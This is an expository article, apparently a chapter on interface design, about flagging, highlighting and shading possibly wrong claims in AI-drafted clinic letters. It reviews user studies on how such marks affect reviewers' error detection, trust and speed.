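The best span to label and the best span to display can differ. In the letter, the smallest wrong span is the "5" in "5 mg twice daily". A mark on one digit is easy to overlook, and the doctor has to read the whole phrase to check the dose anyway. Marking the whole sentence, however, casts doubt on correct claims too. If sentences average 2.5 claims each, 5.4 flagged sentences would cover about 13 of the letter's 40 claims.

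For most clinical claims, a phrase such as "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" is a sensible compromise between marking a single word and a whole sentence. It contains everything the doctor needs to compare with the record. One word may be enough for a misspelled name or the wrong side of the body, while the full sentence makes sense if none of it is supported.

### Recalibrating after updates

A cut-off that works with one model may fail with another, because the new model's scores may be higher or lower for the same chance of error. Ma and colleagues fitted a calibration curve to Qwen3-4B's answers on one set of maths problems and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B's answers on the same set. With isotonic regression, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.17 without the curve to 0.62 with it. A curve fitted to Llama's answers slightly improved Qwen's calibration.

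Changes in the text can have a similar effect. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds for 19 uncertainty scores using 500 examples, then measured how far recall was from the target on new trivia questions. With Llama 3 8B, the average gap was below 5 percentage points for 17 of the scores when the examples were trivia questions too. When the examples were maths problems, the gap ranged from 7 to 30 points. Semantic entropy was among the more stable scores, with a gap of 7 points.

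Thresholds set on one collection of texts sometimes work on another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual answers and tested them on another, and the error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets. The collections were fairly similar, though, and a hospital can't know in advance whether discharge summaries are similar enough to clinic letters for the same threshold to work on both.

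Precision also falls when a better model makes fewer errors. At the loose cut-off, it drops from 30% to 17% if an update cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.5%. A new prompt can also affect how accurate the scores are. In Bakman and colleagues' tests, telling models to answer confidently made many of the scores less accurate, especially those based on GPT-4o mini's token probabilities.

The hospital should therefore repeat the calibration and the recall test whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the type of document. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) also recommends setting one threshold on familiar data and another on shifted data, then using the stricter one. For a review tool, the stricter threshold is the one that leaves fewer risky claims unflagged. This rule worked best in the paper's experiments, but the researchers chose it after seeing the results.

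Between updates, software can track the number of flags per letter. *SHIFT-JEV* recommends tests including CUSUM, which adds up small departures from the usual level and triggers an alert when the total is large enough. A sudden rise from two flags per letter to five would justify an investigation, but people would still have to label some claims to find out whether the drafts or the detector had changed.

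### When to show no flags

Sometimes a draft is better without flags. The clearest case is a new, untested model or document type, because the old recall and precision figures may no longer apply. Flags are also a poor choice if the detector doesn't rank wrong claims above correct ones on local data, or if no cut-off gives acceptable recall without an unmanageable number of false flags. With an error rate of 0.5% and a precision of 3.9%, the doctor would have to check about 26 flags to find one error.

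The interface must show that checking is off. Otherwise, an unchecked letter looks the same as one that was checked and had nothing flagged, and the doctor may read it less carefully. The hospital can still run the detector in the background and compare its hidden flags with the errors people find. This gives the hospital the labelled claims it needs to set a new cut-off.

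## Highlighting suspect spans

Highlighting works only if the reviewer notices a mark, checks the claim under it and corrects the claim if it is wrong. In five experiments, researchers compared what people did with marked and unmarked text. The results ranged from a doubling of accuracy to no benefit, depending largely on how often the marks fell on real errors and how easily people could check the marked claims.

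### Marks that coincide with the errors

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, report the largest effect. They asked people to imagine running a delivery service and to choose, from each pair of SUVs, the one with more cargo space for its length.

The first experiment used no highlighting. Ninety people each made five choices, using either a conventional search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5. On the first four choices, accuracy was 92% with the search engine and 95% with the AI tool. The AI users were also about twice as fast, taking 1.6 minutes per choice instead of 3.4.

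The fifth choice involved a Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give the car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look like the smaller one. Accuracy was 93% with the search engine and 47% with the AI tool. Of the 51 people using the AI tool, 27 got a wrong answer from it, and all 27 chose the wrong car without rechecking a figure. As a group, the AI users rated their tool as reliable as the search users rated theirs.

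In the second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues had 120 people use an AI tool to make three choices. The tool ran on the older GPT-3 because GPT-3.5 didn't return token probabilities. One group saw plain text. A second group saw red highlights on measurements to which the model gave a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw green highlights on the other measurements. The model's error came in the third choice.

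| Display | Correct on the third choice | Average queries on the third choice |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 26% | 2.2 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 |

Both kinds of highlighting were clearly better than none. The difference between them is about two people if the groups were equal in size, which is weak evidence about whether green helps.

Highlighting worked by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among participants who requested the whole comparison in a single query, 5 of 24 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up on the second choice, when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, when it was usually wrong. Only 2 of 19 in the plain-text group did so on either choice. Highlighting made checking much more common, but about half of this group with highlighting still didn't check on the third choice.

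Spatharioti and colleagues tested highlighting under close to ideal conditions. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one of the third choice. Its figures were therefore mostly right and unflagged before that query, often wrong and flagged in red on it, and right again when the person asked a second time. Token probabilities seldom separate right from wrong so neatly. The experiment is best read as an estimate of what highlighting can achieve when nearly every mark is correct and checking takes one more query, and more than four in ten people still chose the wrong car.

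### Marks on the wrong words

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested marks on low-probability tokens without ensuring that the marks fell on actual errors. Thirty programmers at a large US technology company each corrected three short pieces of faulty Python code written by OpenAI's Codex model. They had up to ten minutes for each piece and saw a different display each time: no marks, marks on low-probability tokens, or marks on tokens that people were likely to edit.

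To find the tokens people were likely to edit, the researchers first asked nine other programmers to correct the same code. Six worked on each piece, and the display marked every token that at least four of the six had changed.

| Marks | Average time | Tests passed | Characters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% | 149 |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 122 |
| Tokens likely to be edited | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 92 |

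The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. Programmers with edit-based marks were about 10% faster than those with low-probability marks, which was significant, but their speed advantage over those with no marks was borderline significant. The time limit makes both measures harder to interpret, because 70% of programmers with no marks or low-probability marks ran out of time, compared with 44% of those with edit-based marks. The time saved might have been larger without the limit.

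The two displays marked different parts of the code. In one piece of code that added an unwanted "0" to every result, the edit-based display marked only that "0", while the low-probability display marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". One programmer said of the low-probability marks, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

Marking tokens had a sizeable effect on whether programmers changed them only where a change was plausible. Programmers kept 74% of the tokens with low-probability marks, compared with 77% of the same tokens when the display had no marks. With edit-based marks, they kept 35%, compared with 54% without marks.

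The edit-based display was a best case because it relied on corrections to exactly the same code. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a more general version on the edits that coding tools already record. A hospital could try the same with its stored drafts and signed notes, but the model would learn to flag harmless wording too. It would also fail to flag the errors doctors usually overlook, which are the ones they most need help with.

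Even when the marks were well placed, some programmers couldn't tell whether to delete the marked word, add to it or rewrite the line. On average, they rated the edit-based marks 3.9 out of 7 for usefulness.

### Professional translators

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighting under more realistic working conditions, with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. In the main experiment, 24 of them corrected machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts. Six others provided edits for one set of highlights, and the remaining 12 assessed the results.

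The 24 translators worked with one of four displays, three people per display in each language:

- **No marks.**
- **Human-derived marks** on words that at least two of three other translators had changed.
- **Detector marks** from XCOMET-XXL, a model trained on translation errors that people had marked.
- **Uncertainty marks** from the translation model itself. The researchers ran it ten times with random parts of the network switched off, and marked the words whose log-probabilities varied most.

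None of the displays made translators consistently faster. How fast each person normally worked mattered more. Translators who had used marks later worked on texts without any. On biomedical abstracts, two-thirds had been slower with marks, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds had been faster with them, by up to three times.

Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights in biomedical text led reviewers to check terminology, which was slow, whereas style problems in social media posts were quick to fix. If that is right, highlighting may well slow down the review of clinical documents.

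Translators edited more with marks in Italian but less in Dutch. Italian translators changed 5% of the characters without marks and 12% to 16% with them, while Dutch translators changed 14% without marks and 9% to 11% with them. Sarti and colleagues say cultural differences might explain this. But each group working without marks had only three people, so one or two unusually light or heavy editors could have produced much of the difference.

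The researchers also checked whether people changed marked words because of the marks. In Italian, translators who saw human-derived marks changed 37% of the marked text, while those who saw no marks changed 18% of the same text. In Dutch, the figures were 26% and 28%. The marks seem to have prompted extra edits in Italian but not in Dutch.

The assessors measured quality by counting the errors left in a sample of the translations. The researchers had also inserted 13 serious errors into the texts, such as swapped numbers and wrong medical terms.

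| Marks | Major errors left, Italian | Major errors left, Dutch | Seeded errors marked | Seeded errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 77 | – | 44% |
| Human-derived | 38 | 88 | 65% | 63% |
| Detector | 71 | 104 | 62% | 60% |
| Uncertainty | 77 | 66 | 100% | 60% |

Before editing, the machine translations had 95 major errors in each language. In Italian, translators who saw human-derived marks left roughly half as many major errors as those who saw no marks, but in Dutch they left more. Translators who saw uncertainty marks left the fewest major errors in Dutch, but the marks made almost no difference in Italian. Each group had only three translators and the results differed by language, which is a reason not to rely on any single figure. The assessors also scored the overall quality of each passage and found no notable differences between the displays.

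The results for seeded errors were more consistent. All three kinds of marks raised the share of seeded errors that translators corrected by 16 to 19 percentage points. But translators left 40% of the seeded errors uncorrected even when the display marked all of them. In one seeded error, the translation dropped the "no" from "no significant differences". Three of six translators corrected it without marks, and two or three of six did with marks, depending on the display.

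One reason may be that the displays marked too much acceptable text. They marked between 12% and 20% of the text, and one commenter called the marks "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Most translators thought the marks had neither influenced their editing nor helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the results for the seeded errors suggest that they underestimated the benefit.

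### Colours for different kinds of error

Clinic letters can contain both contradicted and unsupported claims, and a display can give each type its own colour. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. Twelve annotators read AI answers about a fictional company's internal documents, then answered three multiple-choice questions about each. They had five minutes per answer and could open the documents by clicking a button.

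GPT-5 wrote the answers, and the researchers had it insert up to one contradicted claim and one unsupported claim in each. GPT-5 then compared each sentence with the documents and labelled it as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. All the marked displays used these labels. Every annotator saw 20 answers in each display, for a total of 2,880 quiz responses.

| Display | Quiz accuracy | Change from the row above | Statistically clear? |
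|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 0.781 | – | – |
| One colour | 0.844 | +0.063 | Yes |
| Colours by error type | 0.875 | +0.031 | No |
| Colours by error type, with explanations | 0.869 | −0.006 | No |

All three marked displays were clearly better than no marks. Marking suspect sentences in one colour reduced the share of wrong quiz answers from 21.9% to 15.6%. The further gain from a second colour could be due to chance. Annotators also took about 11% longer to finish with two colours than with one, not counting the cases where they ran out of time.

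Two colours can still be useful because the two kinds of claim need different checks. In the specialist's letter, one colour would mark the apixaban dose, which the doctor can compare with the record, and the other would mark the claim about bleeding, which the doctor may need to ask the patient about because the record may not mention it. A hospital whose drafts rarely contain unsupported claims would gain little from a second colour, and one colour is easier to learn.

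The richest display added a short explanation of why each marked sentence was suspect. Annotators tended to rank displays with more information as more useful, placing the one with explanations first and the one with no marks last. Quiz accuracy didn't follow that order. A hospital that chose a display by asking its doctors might therefore pay for explanations that don't help them catch more errors. But with only 12 annotators, the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit from explanations.

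Explanations may also have replaced some checking. Annotators opened the documents about 12 times per 20 answers when the display coloured suspect spans by error type, and about nine times when it also gave explanations. The statistical evidence for this difference was weak, and opening a document doesn't show that someone read it. Some annotators wrote that the explanations let them answer immediately or served as extracts from the evidence.

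Kamei and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong marks. After the main experiment, they showed the annotators 20 new answers with highlights coloured by error type, but flipped the labels on ten of them. Quiz accuracy was 0.786 on those ten and 0.900 on the others. Annotators had scored 0.781 with no marks in the main experiment, so wrong labels may have cancelled out the benefit of highlighting.

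That conclusion is tentative. The ten answers with flipped labels were different from the ten with correct labels, and their questions may have been harder. Everyone also took this test last, so tiredness or practice could affect any comparison with the main experiment. The instructions had warned annotators that marks could be wrong, but there was no clear sign that they opened the documents more often when the labels were flipped.

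### Marking text that is probably right

Some displays also mark text that the software classifies as correct, like the green highlights in the car experiment. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a larger test of this idea, which researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture ran with Accenture business researchers. The test had 140 participants, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, a commentary by an Accenture executive (Chakraborty, 2024).

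Participants had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. For each, they received a ChatGPT draft and the prompt that produced it. They could use as much of the draft as they liked and consult any source. One group saw plain drafts. A second saw possible errors marked in orange and a list of omissions in blue below the draft. A third saw the same markings, plus purple on text that matched terms in the prompt, internal databases or public sources.

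| Display | Omissions detected | Extra time, first summary | Extra time, second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 17% | – | – |
| Errors and omissions | 54% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Errors, omissions and matching text | 48% | 43% | 61% |

Participants without marks also missed more errors than those with marks, by 31% on the first summary and 10% on the second. Adding purple marks did not visibly help participants find omissions, and the group that saw them took much longer than the group without marks. The difference between 48% and 54% may be due to chance, so the main reason not to use purple is the extra time it took.

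Another problem is that purple showed only that terms matched, which is much weaker than showing that a claim is true. The terms "apixaban" and "twice daily" in the specialist's letter both appear in the record, so a similar tool could colour most of the phrase purple even though the dose is wrong, and a doctor might take the colour as confirmation.

The car experiment gives little support for marking correct text either. Red and green highlights together worked about as well as red alone, and people who saw both colours were slightly slower on the two easy choices than people who saw no highlights. It is better to leave probably correct text unmarked by default. A designer who uses red and green should add a label or a different underline, because many colour-blind people have trouble telling the two apart.

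The researchers in the Accenture experiment made the marks with a mixture of software and human work, so an automatic tool might do worse. They told participants that the highlighting tool was hypothetical. They also left some errors unmarked on purpose, but MIT Sloan Management Review gives no separate result for those.

Participants who saw marked text were no more likely than the others to say they had become more aware of which errors to look for. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* quotes the MIT researcher Gosline, who sees this as a sign of overconfidence. As with the translators, participants' own reports were a poor guide to how well they found errors.

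### Panels for omissions

The blue list in the Accenture experiment is the best evidence in the five studies that a display can help reviewers find omissions. Both groups that saw it detected about three times as many omissions as the group without marks. Even with the list, though, participants missed about half of them.

A similar panel for the specialist's letter might read "Possible omission: repeat kidney function test in two weeks", with a link to the clinic note. Building it would be harder than in the experiment, where an omission was something in the prompt that the draft left out, so the prompt served as a checklist. A patient's record contains hundreds of facts that don't belong in a letter to the family doctor, and a panel that listed them all as possible omissions would be useless.

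One solution is to give the software a short checklist for each type of document. The checklist for a clinic letter could cover new diagnoses, medication changes, test results that need action and planned follow-up. The software would search the record for these items and list only those missing from the letter. This would catch the missing blood test if the specialist had recorded the plan, but not if they had only mentioned it to the patient. The hospital can use the omission rates in its own sample of drafts to decide which items to include.

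Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest another option, a margin note where something seems to be missing, so the reviewer doesn't have to work out where to add the missing content. This works well for code, where a missing case belongs at a particular point, and for translation, where the source text shows where the missing words belong. A letter could often mention a follow-up test in any of several places, so a separate panel is probably simpler for letters.

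Fixing marked errors may also distract reviewers from omissions. The code with the unwanted "0" also failed to handle one special case. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based marks submitted code that still had this fault, as did three of the ten with low-probability marks and two of the eleven with no marks. These rates are similar, but those with edit-based marks submitted the faulty code sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 9.1 for low-probability marks and 7.5 for no marks. There were too few programmers to show that the marks caused this difference, but the possibility is a reason to put the omissions panel where the doctor will see it before signing, even if they have dealt with every flag in the text.

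### Why the results differ

The table lists the studies by how the researchers produced the marks.

| Study | Source of the marks | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Token probability, arranged to be low on errors | Correct choices rose from 26% to 53–58% |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Token probability as it came | No benefit |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Other people's edits to the same code | Faster than with low-probability marks; no significant gain in accuracy |
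| MIT Sloan Management Review | Software and people | Omissions detected rose from 17% to 48–54% |
| Sarti and colleagues | Other translators' edits | Seeded errors corrected rose from 44% to 63%; mixed results otherwise |
| Sarti and colleagues | Automatic methods | Seeded errors corrected rose from 44% to 60%; mixed results otherwise |
| Kamei and colleagues | GPT-5 with the source documents | Quiz accuracy rose from 0.781 to 0.844–0.875 |

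The accuracy of the marks explains much of the pattern. Participants' accuracy improved most clearly in the car experiment, where the researchers controlled when the marks appeared, and in the quiz, where the detector could check the text against its source. GPT-5 flagged all 104 wrong sentences in the quiz material and only 19 of the 501 correct ones, for a recall of 100% and a precision of 85%. It had also written the material, which may have made the errors easier for it to find.

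An earlier study, *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output* (Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues, 2021), tested how accurate marks need to be. Seventeen participants corrected translations with marks of varying quality. Some marks came from a real detector with an F1 of about 64%. The researchers made the rest by altering some of the correct labels to simulate detectors with an F1 of 75%, 85% or 95%. They concluded that marks need an F1 of at least 80% to be useful, which the real detector didn't reach. At useful levels, people worked faster and produced better translations, so they weren't trusting the marks blindly.

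Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because translators left 40% of the seeded errors uncorrected even when uncertainty marks covered all of them. The effort of checking probably matters too. A car buyer could check a doubtful measurement with one more query, and a quiz participant could open the documents with one click, but a programmer had to work out what was wrong with the code. Translators had the source text beside them but often had to judge whether a phrase was good enough, and professionals disagree about that. If effort does matter, highlighting should work better on a dose that the record contradicts than on a diagnosis that sounds too certain.

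How much marks help also depends on how carefully people check without them. Most car buyers in the plain-text group accepted the first answer, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Professional translators normally compare every sentence with the source, so marks save them less searching. Doctors who already check each letter closely may gain less than those who skim.

The choice of measure can also hide a benefit. The translators' overall quality scores differed little between displays, even though those who saw marks corrected more of the seeded errors. A few serious mistakes barely affect the average quality of a long text. A hospital that scored only whole letters could miss a rise or fall in the number of wrong doses reviewers caught.

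None of the five experiments tested doctors signing clinical notes, and errors were far more common in them than in most clinical drafts. About 17% of the sentences in the quiz material were wrong, every piece of code had a fault, and the AI made a planned error in one out of three of the car buyers' choices. If GPT-5 kept the same recall and false-positive rate on clinic letters, its precision would fall from 85% to 58% if 5% of claims were wrong, and to 12% if 0.5% were wrong. Its F1 would be about 73% and 21%, respectively. Shenoy and colleagues measured F1 on words, not claims, so their 80% isn't an exact threshold for letters. Still, a detector that helped people in the quiz could easily be too inaccurate for a clinic.

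## Shading text by confidence

Confidence shading varies with each claim's score, whereas highlighting only marks a claim or leaves it unmarked. A claim with a 60% chance of error looks darker than one with a 10% chance, which could help a reviewer decide what to check first. In the experiments so far, though, people who saw graded marks did not clearly find more errors overall, and in one experiment they agreed with the AI more often.

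### From scores to colours

A heatmap needs a rule that turns each score into a colour. In 2008, Vertanen and Kristensson, in *On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, used a simple rule to underline doubtful words in dictated text. If c is the software's confidence in a word, from 0 to 1, the colour is

(red, green, blue) = (1, c, c).

A word with zero confidence is shaded pure red, and the shading fades to white as confidence rises. The table applies this rule to the specialist's letter, using token probability as the measure of confidence.

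| Words | Probability | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| "5 mg", if the model is confident | 0.99 | White to the eye |
| "5 mg", if the model has some doubt | 0.90 | Barely pink |
| "start", where "begin" would also do | 0.50 | Clear pink |

Only the harmless synonym stands out, so a reader could miss the dose. Vertanen and Kristensson found that their underlines were almost imperceptible above a confidence of 0.9, so a doctor would probably overlook the mark on the dose in the second row too.

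Calibration makes the fading worse, because calibrated probabilities of error are small when few claims are wrong. In the earlier example, a raw score of 90% became 32%, which is pale pink on a scale that keeps full red for 100%. The designer can stretch the scale so that full red starts at, say, 30%. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) did something similar by giving more colour steps to the part of the range near the top, where most of its scores bunched.

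A stretched scale needs a legend, because readers may otherwise take full red to mean "almost certainly wrong". The scale also has to stay the same from letter to letter, because if the software stretches it to fit each one, even a letter without errors will contain a full red claim.

The red-to-green scale that Do and colleagues used isn't ideal for colour-blind readers, as they acknowledge. A single colour that fades to white avoids this problem and leaves probably correct text plain. Neither scale helps someone who listens to the text. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2024) investigated changing the audio according to the software's confidence.

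The threshold slider in Villavicencio and colleagues' heatmap reduces clutter, but a reader who sets it high will see no shading even if the draft has errors. The values shown on hover can also mislead. A doctor who sees 0.10 over a dose may read it as a 10% chance of error, when it only means that the model gave the word an average token probability of about 0.9. Unless a team has calibrated the scores, a label such as "low", "medium" or "high" is better because it implies less precision than a number.

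Unshaded text is also ambiguous. The model may have been confident, the score may have fallen below the slider's setting, or the software may not have scored the words. None of these cases shows that the text is true. A red–green scale makes the problem worse because green looks like approval.

Shading also cannot mark words that are missing from the text. Vertanen and Kristensson could mark them because their speech recogniser could estimate the chance that it had skipped a word at a given point. Their display left an underlined gap there, between 1 and 16 pixels wide, with a wider gap for a more likely omission. Like a margin note, such a gap needs the missing words to have a fixed place in the text, which they seldom have in a clinic letter.

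### Word-level shading and medical questions

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how a heatmap affects people's use of a language model's answers. They recruited 275 people in the United States through the research platform Prolific and kept the 192 who passed the screening and attention checks. Participants needed a degree and some experience with language models, but couldn't work in medicine.

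Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of the contraceptive Ocella. GPT-4o mini had written an answer to each in advance, and four of the eight were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or search the web before deciding. The researchers assigned 48 people to each of four displays:

- **No uncertainty:** the plain answer.
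- **One score:** a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty.
- **Words:** the heatmap, with its slider and hover values.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Correct | Opened a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 |
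| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | No clear change | No clear change | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73.0% | 64.8% | No clear change | No clear change | 4.16 |

People who saw the heatmap agreed with the AI more often than those who saw plain text, and were no more accurate. Since half of the AI's answers were wrong, extra agreement with right answers would have raised accuracy and extra agreement with wrong ones would have lowered it. Accuracy hardly moved, so the extra agreement was probably spread about evenly over both. (The paper's text and its table disagree on how often people accepted right and wrong answers, so the overall figures are the safer guide.)

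The increase was small, roughly 20 more answers out of the group's 384. It was statistically significant, but the researchers compared many outcomes, so one such result could be due to chance. None of the differences in accuracy was significant.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level shading reassures people about the details and so makes them more willing to accept the whole text. That would fit a page where most words are pale, but the experiment didn't measure this effect. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, and one reported wanting to double-check when many words were red. Others called the shading "visual noise".

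The diagram of reasoning steps didn't raise agreement, but the share of answers for which people opened a link fell from 55.7% to 31.8%, and web searches fell too. People who saw the diagram were also less confident in their own answers than people who saw plain text. Villavicencio and colleagues think that participants treated the diagram as a check in itself. That would be a serious drawback in a clinic, because the doctor can only find the apixaban error by opening the record.

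Checking didn't guarantee a right answer either. One participant reported verifying answers carefully through web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. The participants were laypeople answering hard questions. A specialist can check a dose in seconds by opening the medication list, so a display that prompts checking may help more in a clinic than it did here.

### Was it the display or the score?

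The four groups read the same answers, but the three uncertainty displays differed in their data source and appearance as well as in the size of the unit they marked. The heatmap used token probabilities. The other two used uncertainty figures that the model generated when prompted, and the researchers adjusted the reasoning-step figures with a further method. One display was a bar, one a diagram and one coloured text.

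Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that each level of detail calls for its own scoring method in practice, and that using one method for all three would have produced displays nobody would build. They also compared the scores side by side and resolved obvious conflicts between them. The experiment therefore compares three whole designs fairly, but it can't show which part of a design caused an effect.

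Token probabilities reflect wording more than factual accuracy, so the heatmap may have raised agreement because important errors looked pale. If so, better scores would help. But any detailed colouring might make an answer look well examined, a problem that better scores would not remove. The drop in link clicks is also hard to interpret, because the diagram also laid out arguments for and against the answer. People may have stopped clicking because of those arguments and paid little attention to the percentages.

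A simple experiment could distinguish between the first two explanations. One group would see the heatmap with its real scores, and another would see the same colours shuffled among the words. If agreement rose equally in both groups, the look of the page would be the cause. A third group could see the heatmap coloured with scores from a detector that had compared the text with a source.

The researchers also deliberately used uncalibrated scores, because current systems might show people scores like these. The scores were still of some use. For example, the bar showed 87% uncertainty for the wrong answer about whether the drug dupilumab was approved for asthma first. Yet the group that saw the bar had the lowest accuracy of the four groups, though the difference could be due to chance.

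### Colouring every phrase

Do and colleagues instead studied which design people like and trust. They ran two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an AI answer and a source text they could assume was correct. In the first experiment, the question was about Beyoncé's films, and about half of the answer was wrong. In the second, the question was about either medicine or human resources.

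Everyone first rated the plain answer, then six marked versions of it. The software coloured every part of the text, coloured only the parts that scored below a threshold, or added a number to every part. It did each of these once with scores for single terms and once with scores for whole phrases, where one wrong term lowered the score of the phrase.

Participants preferred the version that coloured every phrase. When they ranked all seven versions in the second experiment, its average position was 2.6, against 3.6 for the runner-up and 5.1 for plain text. It also raised their trust in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, from 2.6 to 3.3 in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second. In the first experiment, though, the other marked versions raised trust about as much.

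Participants found coloured phrases easier to check than plain text in the first experiment, but in the second the difference could be due to chance. Participants in the second experiment rated text with a number on every term clearly harder to check than plain text (3.6 against 4.8 for ease of checking). The answers in that experiment had 17 or 39 marked terms, compared with 10 in the first, and Do and colleagues think so many may have overwhelmed people. That is a good reason to shade phrases rather than mark every term in a two-page discharge summary.

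These are ratings, and nobody counted how many errors people found. People's preferences did not match their performance in the highlighting experiments, so the ranking is weak evidence that coloured phrases would help a doctor catch a wrong dose. The colours were also unusually accurate, because the researchers had written the errors themselves and built the scores around them.

Higher trust in a half-wrong answer is not obviously an improvement. Do and colleagues argue that the colours brought trust closer to the right level. In the first experiment, the 17 people who had thought the plain answer fairly accurate trusted the AI less after seeing the colours, while the other 87 trusted it more. But people who give an unusually high or low rating the first time tend to give a more moderate one the next, whatever they see in between, which could explain part of the pattern.

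### Two shades and a disclaimer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured the behaviour of 400 people, who each answered two logic questions from an American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After giving a first answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong about half the time.

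One group saw plain advice, another saw advice with a short reminder to verify it, and a third saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The last group saw advice with tokens highlighted in pink if their log-probability was below −0.5 (a probability of about 0.61) and in a stronger red if it was below −1 (about 0.37). The table covers logic questions on which the person's first answer differed from the advice.

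| Advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With two-shade highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting made people clearly more likely to reject bad advice. They also seemed less willing to follow good advice, but that drop was not statistically significant. Of the three, only the disclaimer clearly improved the balance between following good and bad advice. In the jar task, highlighting did little except reduce how often people adopted good advice in full, from 47% to 30%.

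Bo and colleagues conclude that, across both tasks, highlighting affected reliance the least of the three. It also left the worst impression. Compared with people who saw plain advice, those who saw highlights rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, said it gave them less confidence, and spent longer on it. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

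Two features of the experiment make it hard to apply the results directly to review software. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so people who doubted the advice because of a red word weren't supposed to check it. In the car experiment, by contrast, highlighting helped because people asked a further question. Bo and colleagues also manipulated some of the recommendations, so the token probabilities may not reflect GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers. They describe their highlighting method as naive.

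A one-line disclaimer succeeded and takes almost no effort to add. But Bo and colleagues doubt that its success would last, because people may learn to ignore a message they see every day.

### Speech transcripts and image search

Vertanen and Kristensson tested graded marks on speech transcripts long before language models wrote clinical letters. They had 16 people dictate short paragraphs and click on every recognition error. About 8.5% of the words were wrong. The software corrected each error as soon as someone clicked it, so the experiment measured only detection. Each person checked 20 paragraphs in plain text and 20 with a red underline whose shade varied with the software's confidence.

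| Errors | Found in plain text | Found with shading |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81% | 84% |
| Visibly underlined (confidence 0.9 or lower) | 81% | 92% |
| Not visibly underlined (confidence above 0.9) | 82% | 71% |

Overall, shading made no clear difference to how many errors people found or how long they took. With shading, people found significantly more of the errors that were visibly marked. They seemed to miss more of the errors that looked unmarked, although with 16 people that loss could be chance. Both effects were 11 percentage points, so if both are real, shading would help only if more than half of the errors were visibly marked. Judging from the overall figures, about 60% were, which would explain the small net gain.

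Confidence scores from newer speech recognisers are still unreliable for finding errors. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) tested scores from nine recognisers, including systems from Amazon and Google, on 90 English recordings. It used the correct transcripts to pick the best cut-off for each recording, which no real system could do. Even so, average precision was only 41% to 55% and recall 36% to 64%, depending on the recogniser.

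Kuhn and colleagues then had 36 native German speakers correct three transcripts while listening to the recordings once. The display had one kind of mark, a wavy red underline, and the researchers varied the cut-off for applying it. A moderate setting marked about 4% of the words and a high one marked 13% to 21%. Corrections reduced the word error rate by similar amounts in all three conditions: 47% without marks, 48% at the moderate setting and 45% at the high one.

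At the moderate setting, the odds that people would change a word were 2.6 times as high if it was marked. At the high setting, there was no clear link between marks and changes. Participants also rated the dense marks as less correct and more irritating. Of the 16 people who commented on the marks, ten called them irritating and seven said they had started to ignore them. A heatmap that tints every slightly uncertain word could well provoke the same reaction, unless the faint shades are too faint to notice.

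*Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) proposes graded highlighting for image search. Software that looks for targets in satellite or medical images traditionally draws boxes around suspicious regions, but according to the paper, experts typically reject these boxes. Soft highlighting is meant to help person and machine together do better than either alone. The idea may suit images better than prose. Someone can compare the bright and dim regions of a photograph at a glance, but a doctor reads a letter line by line and has to decide whether each phrase is tinted darkly enough to justify opening the record.

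### Hedged wording

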